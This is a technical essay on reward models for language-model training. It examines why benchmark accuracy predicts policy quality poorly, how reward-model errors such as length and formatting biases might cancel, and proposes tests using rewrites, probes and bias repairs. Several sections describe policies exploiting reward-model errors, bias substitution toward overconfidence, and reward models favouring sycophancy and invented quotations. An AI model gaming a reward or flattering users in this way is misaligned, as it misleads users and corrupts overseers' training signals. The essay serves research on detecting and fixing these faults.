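The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 selection. But the policies trained against them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely better than the starting policy. Two of the three were trained on the same mixture of preference data as the top Tulu-based models.

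Meta and Ai2 built Llama Instruct and Tulu, respectively, on the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the gap comes from differences in post-training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues lowered the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325. Other benchmarks would have predicted it no better. On the original RewardBench, for example, the three Llama-based models scored 88.6 to 89.3 and the eight Tulu-based models scored 76.2 to 85.9.

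The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models could rank the starting policy's answers well, so the problem must have arisen during training. The policy may have moved towards answers that these models overrate, as it would if their errors had stopped cancelling out. A single hidden error could also have caused this shift. Malik and colleagues did not identify the cause, though they found that reward models slightly prefer answers written by their own base model.

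A mismatch in prompts mattered less. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data were trained on different prompts from the policy, and the policies trained against them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model instead of using the leading model.

### A benchmark closer to the task

Whether a benchmark predicts a policy's quality also depends on the policy's purpose. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models recognise culturally appropriate answers. Its 8,576 prompts, in ten languages, cover customs, values, safety and idioms, and each has one right answer and three wrong ones. They trained the same Tulu policy with each of 17 reward models on multilingual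 prompts, then tested the resulting policies on three sets of questions about regional knowledge and culture.

CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality ($r^2 > 0.6$, $p < 0.001$). M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. These reward models were also built on various base models, so a difference in base doesn't always prevent a benchmark from predicting policy quality.

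CARB had an advantage because it covers the same kind of knowledge as the final tests. GPT-4o also helped write CARB's questions and graded two of the three tests. M-RewardBench measures general ability, and a reward model can be accurate in general but inaccurate about Vietnamese customs, so the benchmark's weak correlation could arise without hidden errors. M-RewardBench could still hide some errors, because its wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones and a bias against length would raise a model's score. In CARB, right and wrong answers are similar in length.

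Zhang and colleagues also tested what the reward models respond to by editing either the cultural content of answers or only their surface, for example by rephrasing a sentence or removing the name of the culture. Of the five scalar models they tested, the one with the highest CARB score reacted most to changes in content, while the other four reacted more to surface changes. This suggests that the weaker models rely on shortcuts, but it is not evidence that errors cancel.

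*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for answers tailored to individual users. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with the ranking of the trained policies, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. With only six reward models, all three figures could easily be due to chance. The paper also used the same personal criteria to define the benchmark's right answers and to grade the policies.

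### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A weak link between accuracy and policy quality can arise even if the reward model makes no ranking errors at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers a policy currently writes to a prompt:

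$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each training step changes the parameter that controls an answer's probability in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the change is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ up for one and down for the other. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is only 0.005. The ranking is the same, but learning starts 50 times more slowly.

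Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance at the start of training also keeps learning slow afterwards. If $V$ is the average initial variance, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

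Two further theorems concern a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one excellent answer a much higher score than all the others. The other theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the answers one policy tends to write but nearly equal scores to another policy's answers.

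To test this, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on substitute reward models. Five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but left much smaller gaps between scores. The table shows three of the five ordinary models, with all scores on a common scale.

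| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

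Training on the reward model that ranked answers perfectly but with small gaps between their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the experiment's design, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate but slow model. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

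The reward model's accuracy mattered more in longer runs. Policies trained on the substitute reward models stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse as they exploited the models' errors. For best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

This theory fits the results for the Llama-based reward models well. If those models ranked the Tulu policy's answers correctly but gave them similar scores, they would do well in best-of-16 selection and still teach the policy very little. This is a guess, because Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance. The theory is less likely to explain the cultural-awareness results. The training method there takes how far each answer's score is above or below the average for its prompt and divides it by the spread of scores for that prompt, which should offset much of the effect of small gaps.

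Slow learning and a broken cancellation should look different during training. If the policy is only learning slowly from the reward model, its reward barely rises, and longer training should help. If the reward model's errors stop cancelling out, the reward keeps rising while answer quality stalls or falls, and longer training makes the problem worse. Some of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs followed the second pattern, as did the policy that collapsed under RRM-32B in the R-Align experiments, so slow learning can't explain those failures. However, a single exploited error would produce the same curves, and distinguishing it from a broken cancellation requires measuring the reward model's errors one attribute at a time.

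## How can a reward model be tested for cancelling errors?

The standard benchmarks don't test for cancelling errors, but most of the methods needed for such a test already exist. The procedure proposed below combines those methods, but nobody seems to have run all of it on one reward model.

1. Change one attribute of an answer at a time and measure how the score responds.
2. Check whether the model's internal features contain each attribute.
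3. Repair one known bias, see which other results get worse, then repair a second.
4. Train several models with matching benchmark scores and compare them on answers where the usual attributes come apart.
5. Keep one objective out of all tuning, and publish which benchmarks guided the rest.

Changing attributes and repairing biases can reveal cancellation directly. The other steps mainly show where to look for it, or how far to trust a good result.

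### Change one attribute at a time

In the earlier worked example, only correctness matters, but the model's score is correctness + 2 × length − 2 × formatting. Suppose a tester makes an answer one unit longer and leaves everything else alone. The score rises by 2 when it should stay the same. One more unit of formatting lowers it by 2. The tester can then draw up an error budget for any benchmark pair, such as the one in which the right answer is two units longer and two units more formatted:

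| Attribute | Right answer's lead | Points per unit, measured | Points per unit, deserved | Error in the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | 2 | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| Formatting | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

On a single pair, the cancellation could be a coincidence. But across the three benchmark pairs, length contributes errors of 2, 4 and −2, and formatting contributes −2, −4 and 2. Unrelated errors would reinforce each other about as often as they cancelled, so the test is whether two columns of errors have a strong negative correlation.

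The hard part of testing with real answers is changing only one attribute. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't work, because the long ones may also be better written. A language model can rewrite an answer to be longer, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change.

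Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a short answer $y$, the language model first writes a long version and then turns that version back into a short one. The estimated effect of length is the difference between the two rewrites, and the original answer drops out:

$$r(x, y_{\text{long}}) - r(x, y_{\text{long} \to \text{short}})$$

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have their typos corrected, and the correction no longer affects the difference.

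Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to start with a consonant, because the rewrite also removed the typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite would therefore suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The review still scored −5.6 when it was rewritten again to start with a vowel, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as they added more.

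The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so covering ten attributes would cost several hundred dollars, or more for long answers. When the method was applied to real reward models, length, complexity and helpfulness all had smaller effects than a plain comparison of averages suggested. The Korean company NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. By this measure, the correction had achieved less than it seemed to, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

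Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is accurate if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score separately from the attribute under test.

The first condition could easily fail for the errors that matter most here. Suppose the rewriter lengthens a plain answer by one unit and adds one unit of formatting. The score changes by $2 - 2 = 0$, so a single rewrite shows no length error. If the rewriter formats every answer it rewrites, the second rewrite is short but still formatted. It scores 2 points lower than the first, so the double rewrite correctly gives 2. But the rewriter may add formatting when it lengthens an answer and remove it when it shortens one, as many human writers would. The double rewrite then also gives zero, because the errors cancel in the measurement just as they do on the benchmark.

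Simple counts can show whether rewrites meant to change length also change formatting. Shinoda and colleagues measure style by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. If formatting rises and falls with length, the length result is unreliable. Subtler attributes, such as confidence or warmth, can't be counted this way.

An error budget can also leave out an attribute that nobody thought of. Unlike the parts of the skin-friction budget, the listed attributes need not add up to the total, so the tester should report how much of each score gap they do not explain. Automated searches can find more attributes to list. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 that rewrote answers without changing their length. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model rewarded 10 that a leading language model rated unfavorably, including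 triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### Look for each attribute inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one attribute from a reward model's internal features. If a probe can't predict correctness from those features, the model must be reaching its correct verdicts some other way.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark of such probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each attribute, they froze the reward model and trained a classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers with human ratings, then tested it on about 1,000 more. The easy version has two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds a third between them.

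The best model in the main comparison, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model scored 75.2% and 62.0%, so a lot of what the probes detect may come from the language model rather than from training on preferences. No reward model did best on every attribute, and none of the listed models scored above 51.5% on correctness in the hard version.

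Some of the higher probe accuracies may mean very little. Probes on five quite different reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on easy complexity, which would happen if about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the probes always chose it. Before drawing conclusions from a probe's accuracy, a tester should compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a policy. For every attribute, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's results was above 0.8. This is encouraging, but the ten models differed mainly in size and amount of data. More of either tends to improve everything at once, so many other measures might have correlated with the results as strongly.

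A bigger limitation for this purpose is that a probe shows what information a model has, but not how that information affects the score. In the worked example, the flawed and accurate models have the same three features and differ only in their weights, so every probe would give the same result for both.

Comparing the probe with the score's own weights gets closer. Fein and colleagues find a direction $p$ for length by subtracting the average features of short answers from those of long ones and scaling the result to length 1. Since the score is a weighted sum of the features $h$, with weights $w_r$, the part that comes through this direction is

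$$(p \cdot h)(w_r \cdot p)$$

This takes very little compute once the direction is known. If length and formatting contribute large amounts with opposite signs across many answers, the pair is worth examining more closely. The direction may mix length with formatting, though, because the long answers used to find it may also have more formatting.

Probes can also flag unfamiliar answers, where there is no reason to expect the usual errors to cancel. Huo and colleagues grouped rated answers by their internal features and, during policy training, ignored the score of any new answer far from every group. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 62.5% of comparisons, versus 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

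### Repair one bias, then a second

In the worked example, removing either error alone lowers accuracy, but removing both restores it. This recovery is the most specific sign of cancellation, because removing the second error should not help if removing the first had only destroyed useful information.

Score gaps are even more informative than accuracy. On the pair where the right answer is two units longer and two units more formatted, the right answer initially leads by 1. Its lead becomes −3 when only the length error is fixed, 5 when only the formatting error is fixed, and 1 when both are fixed. Each repair alone shifts the lead by 4, in opposite directions, which a tester could see even if accuracy never changed.

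#### Studies that repaired length

Several studies have done the first half of this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word) from the reward. They ran each of three settings with four random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

| | Starting policy | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
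|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Confidence the policy stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with the larger penalty the policy became less accurate on open questions and more confident about its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because the policy can no longer increase its reward by writing more and instead exploits something else that the reward model overrates. They attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which reward models already score low.

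Cancellation could produce the same result if a preference for length had been offsetting a preference for confidence. But the size of the penalty was fixed in advance, not matched to a measured bias, so it may have added a new error instead of exposing an existing one. The 41% accuracy is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 29% to 52%), and the experiment covers one policy and one reward model.

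*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing repairs on a reward model that strongly favoured long answers. One rebalances the training data, and the other, ODIN, separates quality from length. The paper's own method, ALBM, also separates quality from length, but then uses the prompt to determine how much length should count.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where length shouldn't matter | Errors where people preferred the longer answer |
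|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both older repairs lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues think this is because people sometimes have good reasons to care about length, for example when they ask for a full explanation. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, because a model that loses a shortcut should do worse exactly where the shortcut used to work, even without a second error.

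Other repairs had few side effects. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports better instruction following and higher win rates after adjusting for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), the source of the length correction that overshot on FsfairX, reports consistent improvements across four combinations of language model and reward model. Its method corrects 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor.

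That correction did less well when Lamparth and colleagues used it to choose the best of 64 answers. Across five reward models, average accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and for one model from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction inside the same models, as Fein and colleagues do, raised the average to 62.8%. Results therefore depend a lot on which correction is used, and a bad result may reflect the correction more than the reward model.

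#### Confidence and flattery

The strength of a repair also matters. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer high stated confidence only when an answer is right. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.350. Removing half of the confidence signal left it at 0.353, but removing all of it cut the correlation to 0.129. Another Llama-based model also did better with half the signal removed and worse with all of it removed, so some of the preference for confidence was evidently useful.

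Flattery was harder to remove. The five reward models gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they got right without the user's suggestion. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other problem. Again, this looks more like one signal that helps in some cases and hurts in others than two errors that cancel.

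#### Telling the explanations apart

Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating a failed repair at several strengths and training a policy each time. If a weaker repair helps, the full one was too strong. If no strength helps, they conclude that the repair removed something useful.

A tester who judges by benchmark accuracy could mistake cancellation for the second case. In the worked example, removing more than a quarter of the length error reduces the number of correctly ranked pairs by one, and removing more than half reduces it by two, so no amount of removal improves the result. The tester has to repair the formatting error to see that the length preference was never useful.

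Few studies have tried that second repair. Fein and colleagues' test on RewardBench 2 comes closest, and it showed no sign of strong cancellation.

The repairs take little work, since removing a direction needs only a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining. Knowing which second bias to repair is harder, so the error budget should come first.

A tester could also check the method by planting errors. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes a training set in which some answers contain a flattering phrase that is a strong but unreliable sign of quality. Reward models trained on this set are then tested on answers that are flattering but wrong. Planting two such cues with opposite effects would produce a model known to contain cancelling errors. If the method missed those errors, its failure to find any in a commercial model would be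 weak evidence that there are none.

### Compare models that have the same scores

In the worked example, every model with weights $(1, a, -a)$ gets all the benchmark pairs right. In the new pair, the wrong answer is two units longer than the right one and equally formatted. The wrong answer's score minus the right answer's is $2a - 1$, so only models with $a$ below 0.5 rank the pair correctly. Training several models and keeping all those that pass the benchmark, as in history matching, would expose this difference without anyone needing to know the right weights.

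A developer could train versions of a real reward model with different random seeds, base models and mixes of training data, then keep those with matching scores on every benchmark, not just matching averages. Useful test answers separate attributes that normally go together, such as long answers without formatting or hesitant answers that are correct.

Some evidence suggests that reward models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models were almost equally accurate but often chose different answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models learned from labels with different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the trained policies, and models with similar accuracy led to substantially different results. Lamparth and colleagues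 also cite Shen and colleagues, who gave a reward model extra training on contrasting instructions. Its accuracy changed by at most one point, yet people found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% against 50.9%).

This step takes the most compute because it requires training the reward model several times. Retraining only the final layer takes far less, but then all the versions share the same features and probably many of the same errors. Because versions can share errors, their agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. Disagreement between them doesn't always indicate an error either.

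### Keep one objective out of tuning

Simulating the last ice age exposed a fault in the climate model CESM2 because nobody had tuned the model to that period. A reward model developer could similarly hold out one objective. For example, they could leave honesty about uncertainty out of the training data, the choice of weights and the comparison of versions, then measure it once at the end.

The reserved objective has to be measured on a policy's answers after either training or best-of-n selection. Setting aside part of an existing benchmark would not be enough, because Lamparth and colleagues' theorem about fixed benchmarks also covers held-out portions and extra test questions, none of which contain the answers that a trained policy will write. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and flattery, even if the repair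 was aimed at only one of the three.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing bias and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed the bias without strengthening another. Five made answers worse in at least one setting. For another 12, developers reported better policies but did not measure all the other biases that might have grown. For the remaining 13, they did not measure the effect on answer quality after selection or training.

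Reserving an objective for testing may make the reward model worse at something users care about. The test also works only once, because the objective becomes another target when the developer changes the model in response to the result. The test can also be too easy. Ratings of helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated in HelpSteer2 that a model tuned to one would probably pass a test of the other.

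Developers could also publish a list of the benchmarks that guided their work, much as Mauritsen and Roeckner want climate modellers to document their tuning. This takes almost no effort. The list should include benchmarks used to choose weights, filter data or pick the final version, as NVIDIA partly did when it explained how it had used RewardBench.

### Can training prevent the problem?

Developers could also try to separate the attributes during training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome, which adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, which gives a pair with a known winner. The second kind takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated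 question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + e^{\Delta})$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$.

The unrelated questions can remove biases that nobody has named, but they would not always remove cancelling errors. In one pair from the worked example, the right answer is one unit longer and one unit more formatted than the wrong one. With an unrelated question, correctness no longer matters and the remaining difference is $(0, 1, 1)$. The flawed model already scores this as a tie, so it learns nothing from the pair.

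Crome would help if its rewrites broke the link between length and formatting. Suppose making an answer more accurate also makes it one unit longer but adds no formatting. When the old and new versions are paired with an unrelated question, they differ only in length, by $(0, 1, 0)$, and the flawed model prefers the longer one by 2 points. Training then lowers the length weight. The model starts to get the original pairs wrong, and training on those pairs pushes the formatting weight back up. Because both errors shrink together, the developer may never see the drop in accuracy that follows fixing only one.

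*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* creates such pairs more directly, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise policy outputs. To separate the effect of length from that of formatting, the developer would also have to keep the formatting fixed.

Crome's results are good overall. When it used Gemma-2-9B as the base model and compared answers side by side, its RewardBench accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. Crome scored lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of six comparisons and on hard chat in three. On Srivastava and colleagues' reconstruction of reWordBench, which alters the text of RewardBench answers, Crome lost 19.8%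 of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%. Crome is therefore somewhat more robust, but part of its advantage on altered text comes from its higher accuracy on the original text.

None of these tests measured errors by attribute, so they can't show whether Crome removed cancelling errors. Crome also depends on the language model that lists the qualities. If that model lists confident wording as a quality, Crome will train the reward model to prefer it.

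### When the references are disputed

An error budget requires a weight for each attribute, and people disagree about what those weights should be. Reber and colleagues accept that words like "helpful" are partly subjective and that the wording of a rewriting instruction changes what the test measures. Bu and colleagues' results suggest that even the right weight for length depends on the question. A critic could fairly say that the budget replaces one disputed judgement about which answer is better with several about how much each attribute should count.

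The objection is weaker for some attributes than for others, since few people would say that triple spaces improve an answer. It is also weaker for two of the steps. Testers can judge repairs using verdicts on whole answers, and they need a reference to compare matched models only once the models disagree.

People can sometimes agree on whether a weight should be positive or negative without agreeing on its size. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with a separate weight for each behaviour, which is close to a ready-made error budget. Its developers fitted the weights to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed when guided by Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, which is wrong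 whatever the right size may be. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy made ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked a text, and a version that forced every weight to have the right sign gave similar results. However, errors can still cancel when all the signs are correct, because one weight can be too large and another too small.

When people disagree about how many points a feature deserves, the tester can repeat the budget across the full range of views. In the worked example, suppose views on a unit of length range from 0 to 1 point, and views on formatting range from 0 to −1. The model gives length 2 and formatting −2, so it overrates length and underrates formatting whichever of these views is right. But for a user who values each unit of length at 2 points and formatting at −2, the model has no errors to cancel.
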